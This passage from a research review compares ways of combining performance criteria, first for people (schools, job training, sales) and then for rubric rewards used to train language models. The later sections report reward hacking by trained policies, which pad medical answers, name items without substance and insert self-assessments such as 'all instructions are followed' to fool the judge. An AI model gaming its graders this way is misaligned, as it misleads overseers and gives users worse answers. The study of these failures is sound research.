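Changing the list of areas also changed which groups qualified. Five groups were in the top 35% for quality, access and cost. When Ahluwalia and colleagues replaced cost with patients' experience, only two of the five remained and two others joined them. Some groups narrowly missed a standard, such as one that scored 58.5% for access when it needed 60%. Others failed badly on the omitted area. One had an average monthly cost of $823 per patient, against a limit of $457.

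Cut-offs also turn measurement error into differences in pay. Shwartz and colleagues cite their own study of 112 nursing homes for American veterans, which placed the homes in star categories. Of the five lowest-ranked four-star homes, four had more than a 40% chance of belonging in a lower category.

Medicare Advantage, the system of private health plans for older Americans, pays bonuses to plans with at least four stars. *Fluctuating Star Ratings and Medicare Advantage Bonuses*, a 2025 study, found that contracts whose ratings often crossed the four-star line were more likely to receive bonuses, despite only modest differences in average performance. For example, a plan that scores 3.5 stars every year never earns a bonus, while one that alternates between 3 and 4 has the same average and earns it every other year. A plan that averages four stars would earn the bonus every year if its score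 were steady, but fluctuation makes it lose the bonus in years when it falls below four. The study could not fully control for differences between regions and organisations, and some of the changes in ratings may reflect real changes in quality.

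## Evidence from schools, sales, job training and the laboratory

Schools, job-training agencies and sales departments also reward or penalise people according to thresholds. Some studies of them are stronger than most health-care studies because researchers assigned pay rules at random, so only the rule can explain a systematic difference in results. Other studies use administrative records. These seldom isolate a rule's effect as clearly, but they can show when and how people reported their results, details that few would admit in a survey.

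### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 US law, held schools to an all-or-none rule. Each state set a pass mark in reading and mathematics, and a target for the share of pupils who had to reach it. The target applied to the whole school and to each sizeable group within it, such as poor pupils, pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and each main ethnic group. A school that missed the target for any group in either subject failed for the year. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced penalties that grew with repeated failure.

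The rule kept schools from using one group's high scores to make up for another's low ones. It also gave diverse schools more ways to fail. A school with five groups had 12 targets, two for each group and two for the school as a whole. If it had an independent 95% chance of meeting each target, it would pass 54% of the time, while a school with no separate groups would pass 90% of the time. The real gap was probably smaller, since groups in the same school tend to do well or badly together. Under a "safe harbour" clause, a group that missed its target could still count as a success if the share of its pupils below the pass mark had fallen by a tenth in a year.

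Within each group, however, a school got credit only for the number of pupils who passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60, an hour of extra teaching raises any pupil's score by one point, and a school has 30 hours to spare. It can bring one pupil from 30 to the pass mark, or six pupils from 55. Both choices raise the average score equally, but the second produces six times as many passes. Teaching a pupil who already scores 80 produces no extra passes.

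Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. After the federal law took effect, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among those who started furthest behind. The same had happened after the district introduced similar reforms in 1996. Pass marks varied by grade and year, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever mark applied.

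Neither reform was randomised, so something else that changed in the same years could explain the pattern, though its appearance after two separate reforms makes coincidence less likely. Studies of other places and tests have reached mixed conclusions about which pupils gained. In Chicago, at least, requiring every group to succeed did not protect the weakest pupils, because a school could meet a group's target without helping the members furthest from passing.

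### Skill levels and rankings in Tanzania

A scheme with several thresholds need not have this effect. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) reports a two-year trial in a nationally representative sample of 180 Tanzanian public schools. The researchers randomly assigned 60 schools to each of two bonus schemes and 60 to a control group with no bonus. The schemes covered teachers of reading and arithmetic in the first three grades. Each had a budget of about $3 per pupil, and the average bonus was roughly half a month's pay.

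The "Levels" scheme paid teachers for each skill that each pupil mastered, from counting and recognising letters to division and reading comprehension. Pupils either passed a skill or did not, so a teacher's bonus was a weighted sum of many small thresholds, one for each pupil and skill.

The organisers divided a grade's budget equally among subjects, then among the skills in each subject, and set the payment per pass by dividing each skill's share by the number of pupils who passed it. If the budget for addition was $1,000 and 250 pupils passed, each pass earned $4. Skills that fewer pupils mastered therefore paid more per pass. In the third grade, a pass in multiplication earned the teacher $1.74 and a pass in addition $0.33. Equal weights favour easy criteria, and this method is a practical way to counter that because it raises the payment for a hard skill without anyone having to measure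 the effort it takes. The average school had only 1.6% of the pupils in the scheme, so a teacher had almost no influence over the payment per pass.

The other scheme, Pay for Percentile, paid teachers according to their pupils' ranks instead of using pass marks. It grouped pupils with similar earlier scores and ranked them within each group at the end of the year. A teacher earned 99 points for a pupil in the top 1% of a group, none for one in the bottom 1%, and a number in proportion to rank for those in between. In the first year, a teacher earned $1.77 per subject for a top pupil and $0.89 for a median pupil. Each pupil competed only with similar pupils elsewhere, so a teacher with a weak class was not at a disadvantage. Moving any pupil up one place earned the teacher the same amount.

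Mbiti and colleagues' model of the two schemes predicted that teachers would put in more total effort under the ranking scheme, and that Levels would lead them to concentrate on pupils in the middle. They checked these predictions in the trial with two kinds of test. All pupils took the official test that determined the bonuses, and a sample also took a research test that did not affect bonuses. The table gives the average effect on combined scores, in standard deviations, compared with the control schools.

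| Test | Year | Levels | Pay for Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus test | 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Bonus test | 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Research test | 1 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Research test | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.22 would move a pupil from the middle of the control group to about the 59th percentile. On the research test, only the second-year gain under Levels was clearly distinguishable from zero. Levels had the larger estimate in every row, but its second-year lead was borderline significant on the bonus test and could easily have been due to chance on the research test. The results suggest that Levels, the simpler scheme, did at least as well as the one that theory favoured. It was also more cost-effective, partly because it needed only one round of testing and no records linking each pupil's results from year to year.

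Under Levels, the second-year gain on the bonus test was more than twice the gain on the research test, although the two tests had very similar content. Mbiti and colleagues think this is probably because teachers encouraged pupils to take the bonus test seriously. Cheating is a less likely explanation, because outside teams ran and scored the test, checked pupils against photographs and gave them one of ten versions at random. Higher attendance may also have affected the result, since the share of pupils who took the bonus test that year was five percentage points higher in Levels schools than in control schools. When the researchers allowed for the most extreme effects this difference could have had, the plausible range for the mathematics gain under Levels was −0.02 to 0.32.

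The researchers did not find the feared neglect of weak pupils. In the first year, the best pupils tended to gain most under both schemes, especially under Pay for Percentile. By the second year, the researchers detected no difference in gains between the five bands of starting ability under either scheme. Scores also did not bunch just above the pass marks, as they might have if teachers had concentrated on getting borderline pupils to pass. Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) found similar results for a cheaper version of the programme, which improved basic reading and arithmetic with no systematic difference by starting score in any year.

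The pass marks covered a wide range of difficulty, so most pupils had some skill within reach, much as even the lowest-scoring doctors in the Hawaiian scheme had another threshold nearby. Each skill in a subject had the same budget, so the prices imply that about five times as many third-graders passed addition as passed multiplication. Under an all-or-none rule that paid only for pupils who mastered every arithmetic skill, at most about a fifth of those who passed addition could have earned their teacher anything. The trial did not test such a rule, or a single pass mark, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from having many thresholds.

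The researchers also looked for harm to work that earned no bonus, which the multitask model predicts when tasks compete for time. They found none in science, where the estimated effects were small, mostly positive and statistically insignificant under both schemes. Teachers may have had time to do more of the rewarded work without doing less of anything else, because in Tanzania other activities and absence from class took up almost half of planned teaching time. However, the researchers found no change in attendance and only weak signs of other changes in teachers' behaviour. The gains also seem to have faded. When third-graders from the first year reached the fourth grade, where teachers earned no bonus, their scores were not clearly higher than those in control schools.

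Clarity may explain part of the result. Teachers under Levels knew which skills to teach, while those under Pay for Percentile had to guess how their pupils would compare with others nationally. Both groups overestimated their bonuses, expecting about 525,000 shillings under Levels and 430,000 under Pay for Percentile, when the average payment was 226,000. If expected earnings drive effort, Pay for Percentile offered a weaker incentive for the same money. This is an interpretation, since the two schemes differed in several ways at once and the trial did not isolate the effect of each difference.

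Another randomised trial, in western China, favoured ranking. *Pay by Design* compared three ways of scoring teachers and found that Pay for Percentile outperformed schemes based on a class's average score or average gain. This is consistent with the other trial, because all three Chinese schemes were contests between teachers and none paid a fixed amount for mastering a particular skill. Under a class average, a teacher can also offset one pupil's poor progress with another's larger gains, whereas Pay for Percentile holds a separate contest for each pupil. A pay rule can do little where teachers lack the means to respond to it. Mbiti and colleagues cite a Ugandan trial in which Pay for Percentile had almost no effect overall but raised scores by 0.11 standard deviations in schools that had textbooks.

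### Choosing when to report a result

Job-training agencies offered an unusual chance to study gaming because their staff could choose the date on which an outcome counted. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes a US programme for poor adults that began in 1982 and worked through more than 620 local centres. The government set each centre annual standards for several measures and gave the most weight to the share of trainees who had a job when the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their standards received modest additions to their budgets.

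Under the previous programme, centres could keep a case open as long as they liked. Some kept trainees on their books for two or three years after the last contact, which prevented them from counting as failures. The new rules required a centre to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days, but staff could still choose a date within that limit. Their records show that if a trainee had a job on the last day of training, staff usually closed the case immediately, before the job could end, and if the trainee was unemployed, they waited until the person found work or the 90th day came.

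Waiting can raise the reported employment rate even if the centre does nothing else. Suppose half of all trainees have a job on the last day of training and a quarter of the others find one in the next 90 days. By waiting, the centre can report 62.5% in work instead of 50%. Courty and Marschke estimate that requiring centres to report on the day training ended would have lowered reported employment rates by 20% on average, which is proportionally about the same difference as in this example.

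The annual standard gave centres a second way to game timing. At the end of the year, a typical centre still had some unemployed trainees whose cases it could close immediately or carry into the next year. The following example assumes a standard of 64%, ten such trainees and 200 cases already closed.

| Trainees in work so far | Rate if the ten wait | Rate if the ten count now | Better choice for the centre |
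|---|---|---|---|
| 145 of 200 | 72.5% | 69.0% | Close the cases now |
| 131 of 200 | 65.5% | 62.4% | Wait until next year |
| 110 of 200 | 55.0% | 52.4% | Close the cases now |

A centre just above the standard can protect its award by waiting to close the cases of unemployed trainees, which count as failures. A centre far above the standard can absorb these failures, and one far below has already lost the award, so both do better to record them now than carry them into the next year. The records showed that centres did close unemployed trainees' cases sooner when they were far above or far below the standard. A wish to give trainees more time to find work would not easily explain this difference in timing.

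This gaming seems to have harmed trainees as well as inflating the figures. Courty and Marschke report that the centres that did the most gaming had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, and suggest that managing the dates took staff time away from training. Their detailed study, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), likewise concludes that the gaming harmed the programme's true goal. But the comparison between centres is not an experiment, and some of the relationship could run the other way, because centres with poor training may have had more failures to hide.

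The programme also shows how two criteria can reward the same shortcut. Alongside the employment rate, the government measured the cost of each successful placement. Budgets were fixed, so a centre could lower this cost only by having more trainees in work when it closed their cases. With a budget of $1 million, for example, raising the number in work from 240 to 260 cuts the cost per placement from about $4,170 to $3,850. The measure was intended to encourage efficiency, but it gave centres another reason to favour quick placements. Officials came to believe that it discouraged longer training, and they phased it out in 1990.

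In the same year, they replaced employment on the closing date with employment and earnings over the following three months. This made it harder to gain from choosing a favourable closing date, but staff adapted. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at 13 centres. Of the 11 who answered questions on the change, nine said caseworkers had begun monitoring trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare or transport during that period, and caseworkers pressed employers not to dismiss trainees before it ended. All the managers said they offered no placement help or counselling after the three months. Some of this support may have helped people keep their jobs for longer, but centres timed its end to suit the measure rather than trainees' needs.

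Most organisations do not record their timing decisions in such detail. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a test for gaming that does not require observing it directly. A useful measure should rise and fall with the true goal. If that correlation weakens once rewards depend on the measure, people have probably found ways to raise it that do not serve the goal. Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with this in data from a public organisation. The test requires an independent estimate of the true goal, which can be expensive. An experimental evaluation covering 16 of the training centres took seven years and cost more than $21 million by one estimate.

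Other studies of employment services find gaming more consistently than they find benefits. Barnow and Smith (2004) conclude in their review, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, that incentives mostly failed to increase the average effect of training. The incentives did more to induce strategic behaviour and cream skimming (choosing applicants who are likely to find work anyway). Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied contracts that moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results. They also found cream skimming and other gaming, but with little effect on programme outcomes. Paying only for results appeared to increase placements among workers who were easier to employ, but their jobs did not last longer.

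### Sales at the end of the fiscal year

Salespeople and executives often have pay that jumps or accelerates when annual revenue reaches a target. Someone close to the target in the last month of the year can work harder, offer a discount, or persuade a customer to order now instead of a few weeks later. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for linear pay partly because it removes such opportunities.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for the effect of pay deadlines in the revenues of manufacturing firms. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, which makes it possible to separate this effect from ordinary seasonal changes in sales. For example, if a whole industry sells more in December, customers may buy more then, but if firms whose fiscal year ends in June also sell more in June, the deadline is a better explanation. After adjusting for seasonality,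 Oyer found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also varied with the fiscal year.

The dip after the deadline suggests that some orders had been moved forward. Suppose a customer planned to spend $100,000 in January, and a salesperson offers 10% off to close the deal in December. The salesperson may earn a bonus, but the firm loses $10,000 on an order it would have had anyway. However, sales would rise and fall in a similar way if staff worked unusually hard before a deadline and rested afterwards. Firm-level revenue data cannot separate these explanations, so Oyer's results are stronger evidence of the timing pattern than of its cost. Bond found no similar rise in Hawaiian doctors' screening rates near the end of the bonus period. Doctors are less able than salespeople to change the timing of a transaction, and cannot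 cut its price to do so.

### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can see how participants divide their effort and whether they report it honestly. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) had participants act as employers and workers. Workers chose how much costly effort to put into each of two tasks, but a binding contract could reward only one of them. Employers could offer a piece rate for that task or promise a voluntary bonus, which they could pay after seeing both results. Almost all workers on the piece rate concentrated on the paid task and neglected the other, as the multitask model predicts. Those promised a bonus put substantial effort into both, and many employers paid it. Most employers came to prefer the bonus.

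The bonus let employers judge the two tasks together, but it was not an all-or-none reward, because it had no fixed standard and the worker had to trust the employer. Employers also chose the contracts, so part of the difference may reflect what workers inferred from that choice.

Experiments on cheating usually involve a single task. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), participants worked on word puzzles and reported their own results. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their performance than people told to do their best, even when reaching the goal earned no money. They were especially likely to do so when they fell just short.

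Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, came closer to comparing pay rules. Their participants also made words from jumbled letters and reported their own scores. Some were paid a fixed amount per word, some a bonus for reaching a target, and some a bonus for outperforming others. Actual output was similar under all three rules, but participants with a target made significantly more false claims than those under either of the other rules. A false claim adds only one word's pay under the per-word rule, but it can earn the whole bonus for someone who is one word short of a target.

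An all-or-none reward creates the same temptation for anyone who has met every criterion but one. Few laboratory experiments test this directly by paying one group a weighted sum for several tasks and another only for succeeding at all of them, and none of these three did. The three experiments separately support two parts of the theory, that people neglect unpaid tasks and that they are tempted when close to a threshold. They do not show which rule would produce better work when an employer can measure every task.

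## Experiments with rubrics: adding criteria up or requiring them together

Researchers who train language models can keep the criteria fixed, change only the rule that combines them, and train again from the same starting point. This is hard to arrange with people, but few researchers have done it with models. Shan and Shao tabulate the combination rules of 19 methods, and none is all-or-none, although one multiplies scores across steps of reasoning. The existing comparisons have conflicting results on whether requiring criteria together helps, and they also differ in their judges, their tests and the number of criteria they tie together.

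### One medical checklist under several rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most controlled comparison. Its researchers used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on patients' questions with checklists of roughly 30 criteria each. They then measured the models' coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the share of available points that answers earn on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, about two per conversation, that were not used in training. These assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for this patient, for example whether it states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

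The table gives results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs for each reward. "Untrained" means Qwen3-4B before this training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped, each group all-or-none | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
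| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-none (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Whole checklist rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1 points, to less than half its starting value. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the experiment and saved the model at intervals, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

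Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria, and gave no weight to formatting criteria or duplicates. If the original weights had been equal, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight to about 38%.

For the grouped reward, a language model sorted each checklist into two to five groups, and the training judge passed or failed each group as a whole. For example, the 32 criteria for a patient's question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident became four groups: recognising an emergency (25% of the weight), explaining possible causes (51%), describing the tests to expect (15%) and communicating clearly (9%). The wording of the criteria stayed the same, so the gain of 8.9 points over the weighted sum came from the change in the scoring rule. The worst of the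 three grouped runs scored 31.9, higher than the best weighted-sum run at 28.4.

ProRubric, the paper's own method, uses the same groups but rewrites each as a short description ending in a failure clause. This clause names something that voids the whole group, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. In medicine, the rewriting added only 1.9 points to appropriateness, less than the typical variation between runs.

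How strictly the judge scored each group made no measurable difference either. When the judge gave each rewritten group a mark from 0 to 3 instead of a pass or fail, both scores stayed within a point of ProRubric's. Giving the original checklist a single mark from 1 to 10 worked just as well. The researchers therefore do not claim that all-or-none is the better rule. In all the successful rewards, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward by itself.

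The results at 8B were similar. The weighted sum cut appropriateness from 62.5 to 29.5. Appropriateness was about 41 with the original criteria grouped, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the overall mark.

None of these rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness score at either model size. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model can restore it, but mainly by limiting what the policy learns. With the strongest penalty, ProRubric scored 53.6 for appropriateness on the 4B model but only 28.4 for coverage. A weaker penalty gave a more useful compromise, with 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The weighted sum with the same weaker penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7.

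Training the 4B model to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage. The examples came from the same data collection as the checklists, so the data alone does not explain the collapse. However, imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1.

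### What each reward paid for

The researchers also tested the rewards without training a model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to resemble patterns in the trained policies' answers, and recorded how each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric | One overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
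| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase row shows how much a reward moves when nothing of substance changes. Against that baseline, inserting a name raised the weighted sum a lot, while removing the most important advice barely lowered it. If the two effects add up, an answer with both changes would gain about 6 points.

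Grouping stopped the reward for names but did not much increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, probably because most groups were already failing and had no credit left to lose. Grouping therefore probably helped more by no longer rewarding filler than by penalizing omissions. This fits the formula for marginal incentives under an all-or-none rule, in which meeting one criterion adds little to the expected reward when the others in its group are unlikely to be met.

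### Length and the choice of judge

The trained policies wrote answers three to four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible explanation for the results. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury a referral in verbose text. ProRubric's policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

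But shortening the answers did not solve the problem. Halving the length limit under the weighted sum made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The weighted sum still favored material that earned points easily, so the policy kept choosing it and just included less. With both policies limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, a blind judge preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference.

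The measured size of the collapse depends heavily on the judge. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that scored the main results, the weighted sum lost 28.1 points of appropriateness. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, it lost only 8.2 points, and its coverage rose much more. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores overall, but appropriateness still fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. The same judge scored the grouped original criteria at 22.4 and ProRubric at 20.3, so the order of the grouped variants is less certain than their lead over the weighted sum.

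Physicians did not score the trained models' answers. In a separate check against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement and the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was wider on criteria about the complexity of responses, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. This matters when one policy writes much longer answers than another.

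Judges who saw no rubric confirmed that training on the weighted sum had made the medical answers worse. In pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. The judges disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 33% of pairs with a clear winner, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%, so it is unclear whether ProRubric's training improved the medical answers overall or only did less harm than the weighted sum.

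### Science, dialogue and writing

The collapse was largest in medicine. To compare four domains, the researchers scored answers to 200 prompts from each on four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns show how this score changed after training, and the last two show how much the weighted sum rewarded edits to the untrained model's answers.

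| Domain | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Payment for naming an item | Payment for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

An answer can meet many of the criteria in medical checklists just by mentioning something. Science criteria more often require a derivation, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the science reward unchanged. But every rubric rewarded unrequested material that was correct and relevant, and in all four domains such additions made answers more likely to fail the criterion on padding. A policy trained on the science rubric could therefore become less focused by adding real content.

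In dialogue, grouping the original criteria worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while grouping the original criteria, giving an overall mark, or rewriting each criterion on its own recovered little. Both the wording and the grouping therefore seem to matter in science. The researchers could not explain why writing improved. Four domains are also too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's size, since science questions had about 7.5 criteria each and the others had 27 to 32.

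The science result also depends on how much a reader values completeness. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the weighted-sum policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model's in 3. The other, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the weighted-sum policy's answers in 15 and the untrained model's in 151. The trained answers covered more of what the research questions asked for but were much more likely to include padding, and the two judges weighed coverage and padding differently.

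### Following every instruction

An experiment at Meta came closer to a pure all-or-none reward. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as to recommend five to eight hikes in order of walking time, under headings in a particular format. They compared an all-or-none reward with a fractional one, equal to the share of criteria met, and a mixed one, the average of the other two.

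They tested the policies on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations, which covers instructions given in a single message, carried over from earlier in a conversation, or set in the system prompt (a developer's standing directions to the model). The scores are the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

| Reward | Single message | Carried over | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
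| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-none | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-none reward had the best average, but the benchmark uses the same rule to score answers, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each task has ten criteria. A policy that always meets nine of them earns an average fractional reward of 0.9 but scores zero on the benchmark. A policy that meets all ten half the time and six otherwise earns only 0.8 but scores 50%. The first policy therefore ranks higher under the fractional reward even though it does worse on the benchmark.

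That match is reasonable if users need every instruction followed, but it makes the result weak evidence about quality in general. The results also varied by category. The fractional reward did best on carried-over instructions, by 8 points, but on single messages it left the policy almost 11 points worse than before training. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and do not report repeated runs. The mixed reward's reported average is 55.7, the same as its single-message score, but its three category scores average 52.8. If 52.8 is correct, the mixed reward came last, though the all-or-none reward leads either way.

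He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward may also have been noisier, because a judge can be wrong about each criterion. This is possible, since random judge errors are less likely to make an all-or-none rule rank a worse answer above a better one.

An all-or-none rule also increases the penalty for failing a safeguard criterion. Early policies learned to add lines such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to wrongly pass their answers. The team added two criteria to every prompt, one against such self-evaluation and one against answers that stop mid-sentence. If a prompt has eight other criteria, failing one of these two lowers a fractional reward by a tenth of its maximum but reduces an all-or-none reward to zero. The team reports that the added criteria stopped the problem.

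### Discounting credit that depends on something else

Lv and colleagues argue that weighted sums are flawed because they leave out how criteria depend on each other. An answer can earn credit for using evidence even if it has the facts wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice. They use the term "false credit propagation" for such cases, where a criterion adds or subtracts reward even though the condition that makes it relevant isn't met.

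Their method, GEAR, first has a language model mark which criteria in each rubric depend on which. If a prerequisite fails, the criterion that depends on it keeps 60% of its credit when the dependency is weak, 20% when it is strong, and none when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite holds. GEAR then applies the soft discount described in the section on all-or-none theory, working from prerequisites to dependants, so a doubtful prerequisite lowers the credit of every criterion that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

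Suppose an answer is graded on three equally weighted criteria: getting the facts right, citing evidence, and explaining that evidence. Citing evidence depends strongly on getting the facts right, and explaining the evidence depends weakly on citing it.

| Criterion | Judge's score | Calculation | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are right | 0.4 | no prerequisite | 0.40 |
| Cites evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) | 0.47 |
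| Explains the evidence | 0.8 | 0.8 × (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.6) | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.70 | | 0.50 |

A hard gate that counted any score below 0.5 as a failure and removed everything that depended on it would leave an average of only 0.13.

Lv and colleagues trained two models three times with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft discount (GEAR) |
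|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate used the same dependencies as GEAR, so it lacked only an allowance for doubtful verdicts. People labelled whether a criterion's credit was deserved in 300 cases. The hard gate kept only 23% of the deserved credit, while the soft discount kept 65% and still removed most of the undeserved credit.

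Lv and colleagues tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion while keeping the weighted sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A designer who cannot change the training code could therefore get about half of GEAR's gain by rewriting the criteria.

The main scores came from a model in the same family as the training judge, but the ranking stayed the same when the judge changed. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties. But they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would find them correct.

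### Letting the judge combine the criteria

Before these studies, Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum with a single overall mark from the judge. Across HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the single mark gave the strongest results overall. They found the weighted sum offered more control but could be brittle.

The checklist still mattered in a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, where a policy scored 35.9% if its training judge had a checklist and 23.9% if the judge gave an overall mark without one. The weights mattered much less. A policy trained with a rubric without importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Training with only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%. HealthBench's criteria reward breadth, so a policy trained on a few essentials is at a disadvantage, even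 if its answers are more focused.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would have kept its advantage on HealthBench. The GPQA results do not have this weakness because each question has a fixed correct answer.

In a small experiment on logic problems, the similarly titled *Rubric as Reward* trained a three-billion-parameter model with separately weighted criteria for the answer, the validity of each step and the format. This worked better than merging the same signals into one score. The best version solved 51.8% of 166 hard problems, 6.6 percentage points (11 problems) above the baseline. Programs checked all three criteria, so a judge's overall impression could add little.

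### Weak judges and missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that training raised rubric scores while making answers worse, but they attribute the problem to the judges and the contents of the rubrics. All their runs used a weighted sum. Their rubrics came from RubricHub, which also supplied the medical checklists for ProRubric.

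They trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked each criterion that the training judge had newly passed. During medical training, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the weak judge's policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong judge's policy kept improving.

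The training reward does not reveal such a peak, since it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers given the rubric, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers given only the question. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak.

Training with a stronger judge did not remove the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

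Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this gap to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not train on a rubric with more criteria against bad content.

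In the ProRubric experiments, changing how the criteria were combined changed the result even though the criteria stayed the same, so missing criteria cannot be the whole explanation. But the experiments also support part of Mahmoud and colleagues' account. In one variant, the researchers added a criterion that each answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion made up between one sixth and one third of the total weight in the weighted sum.

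| Rule | Appropriateness | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

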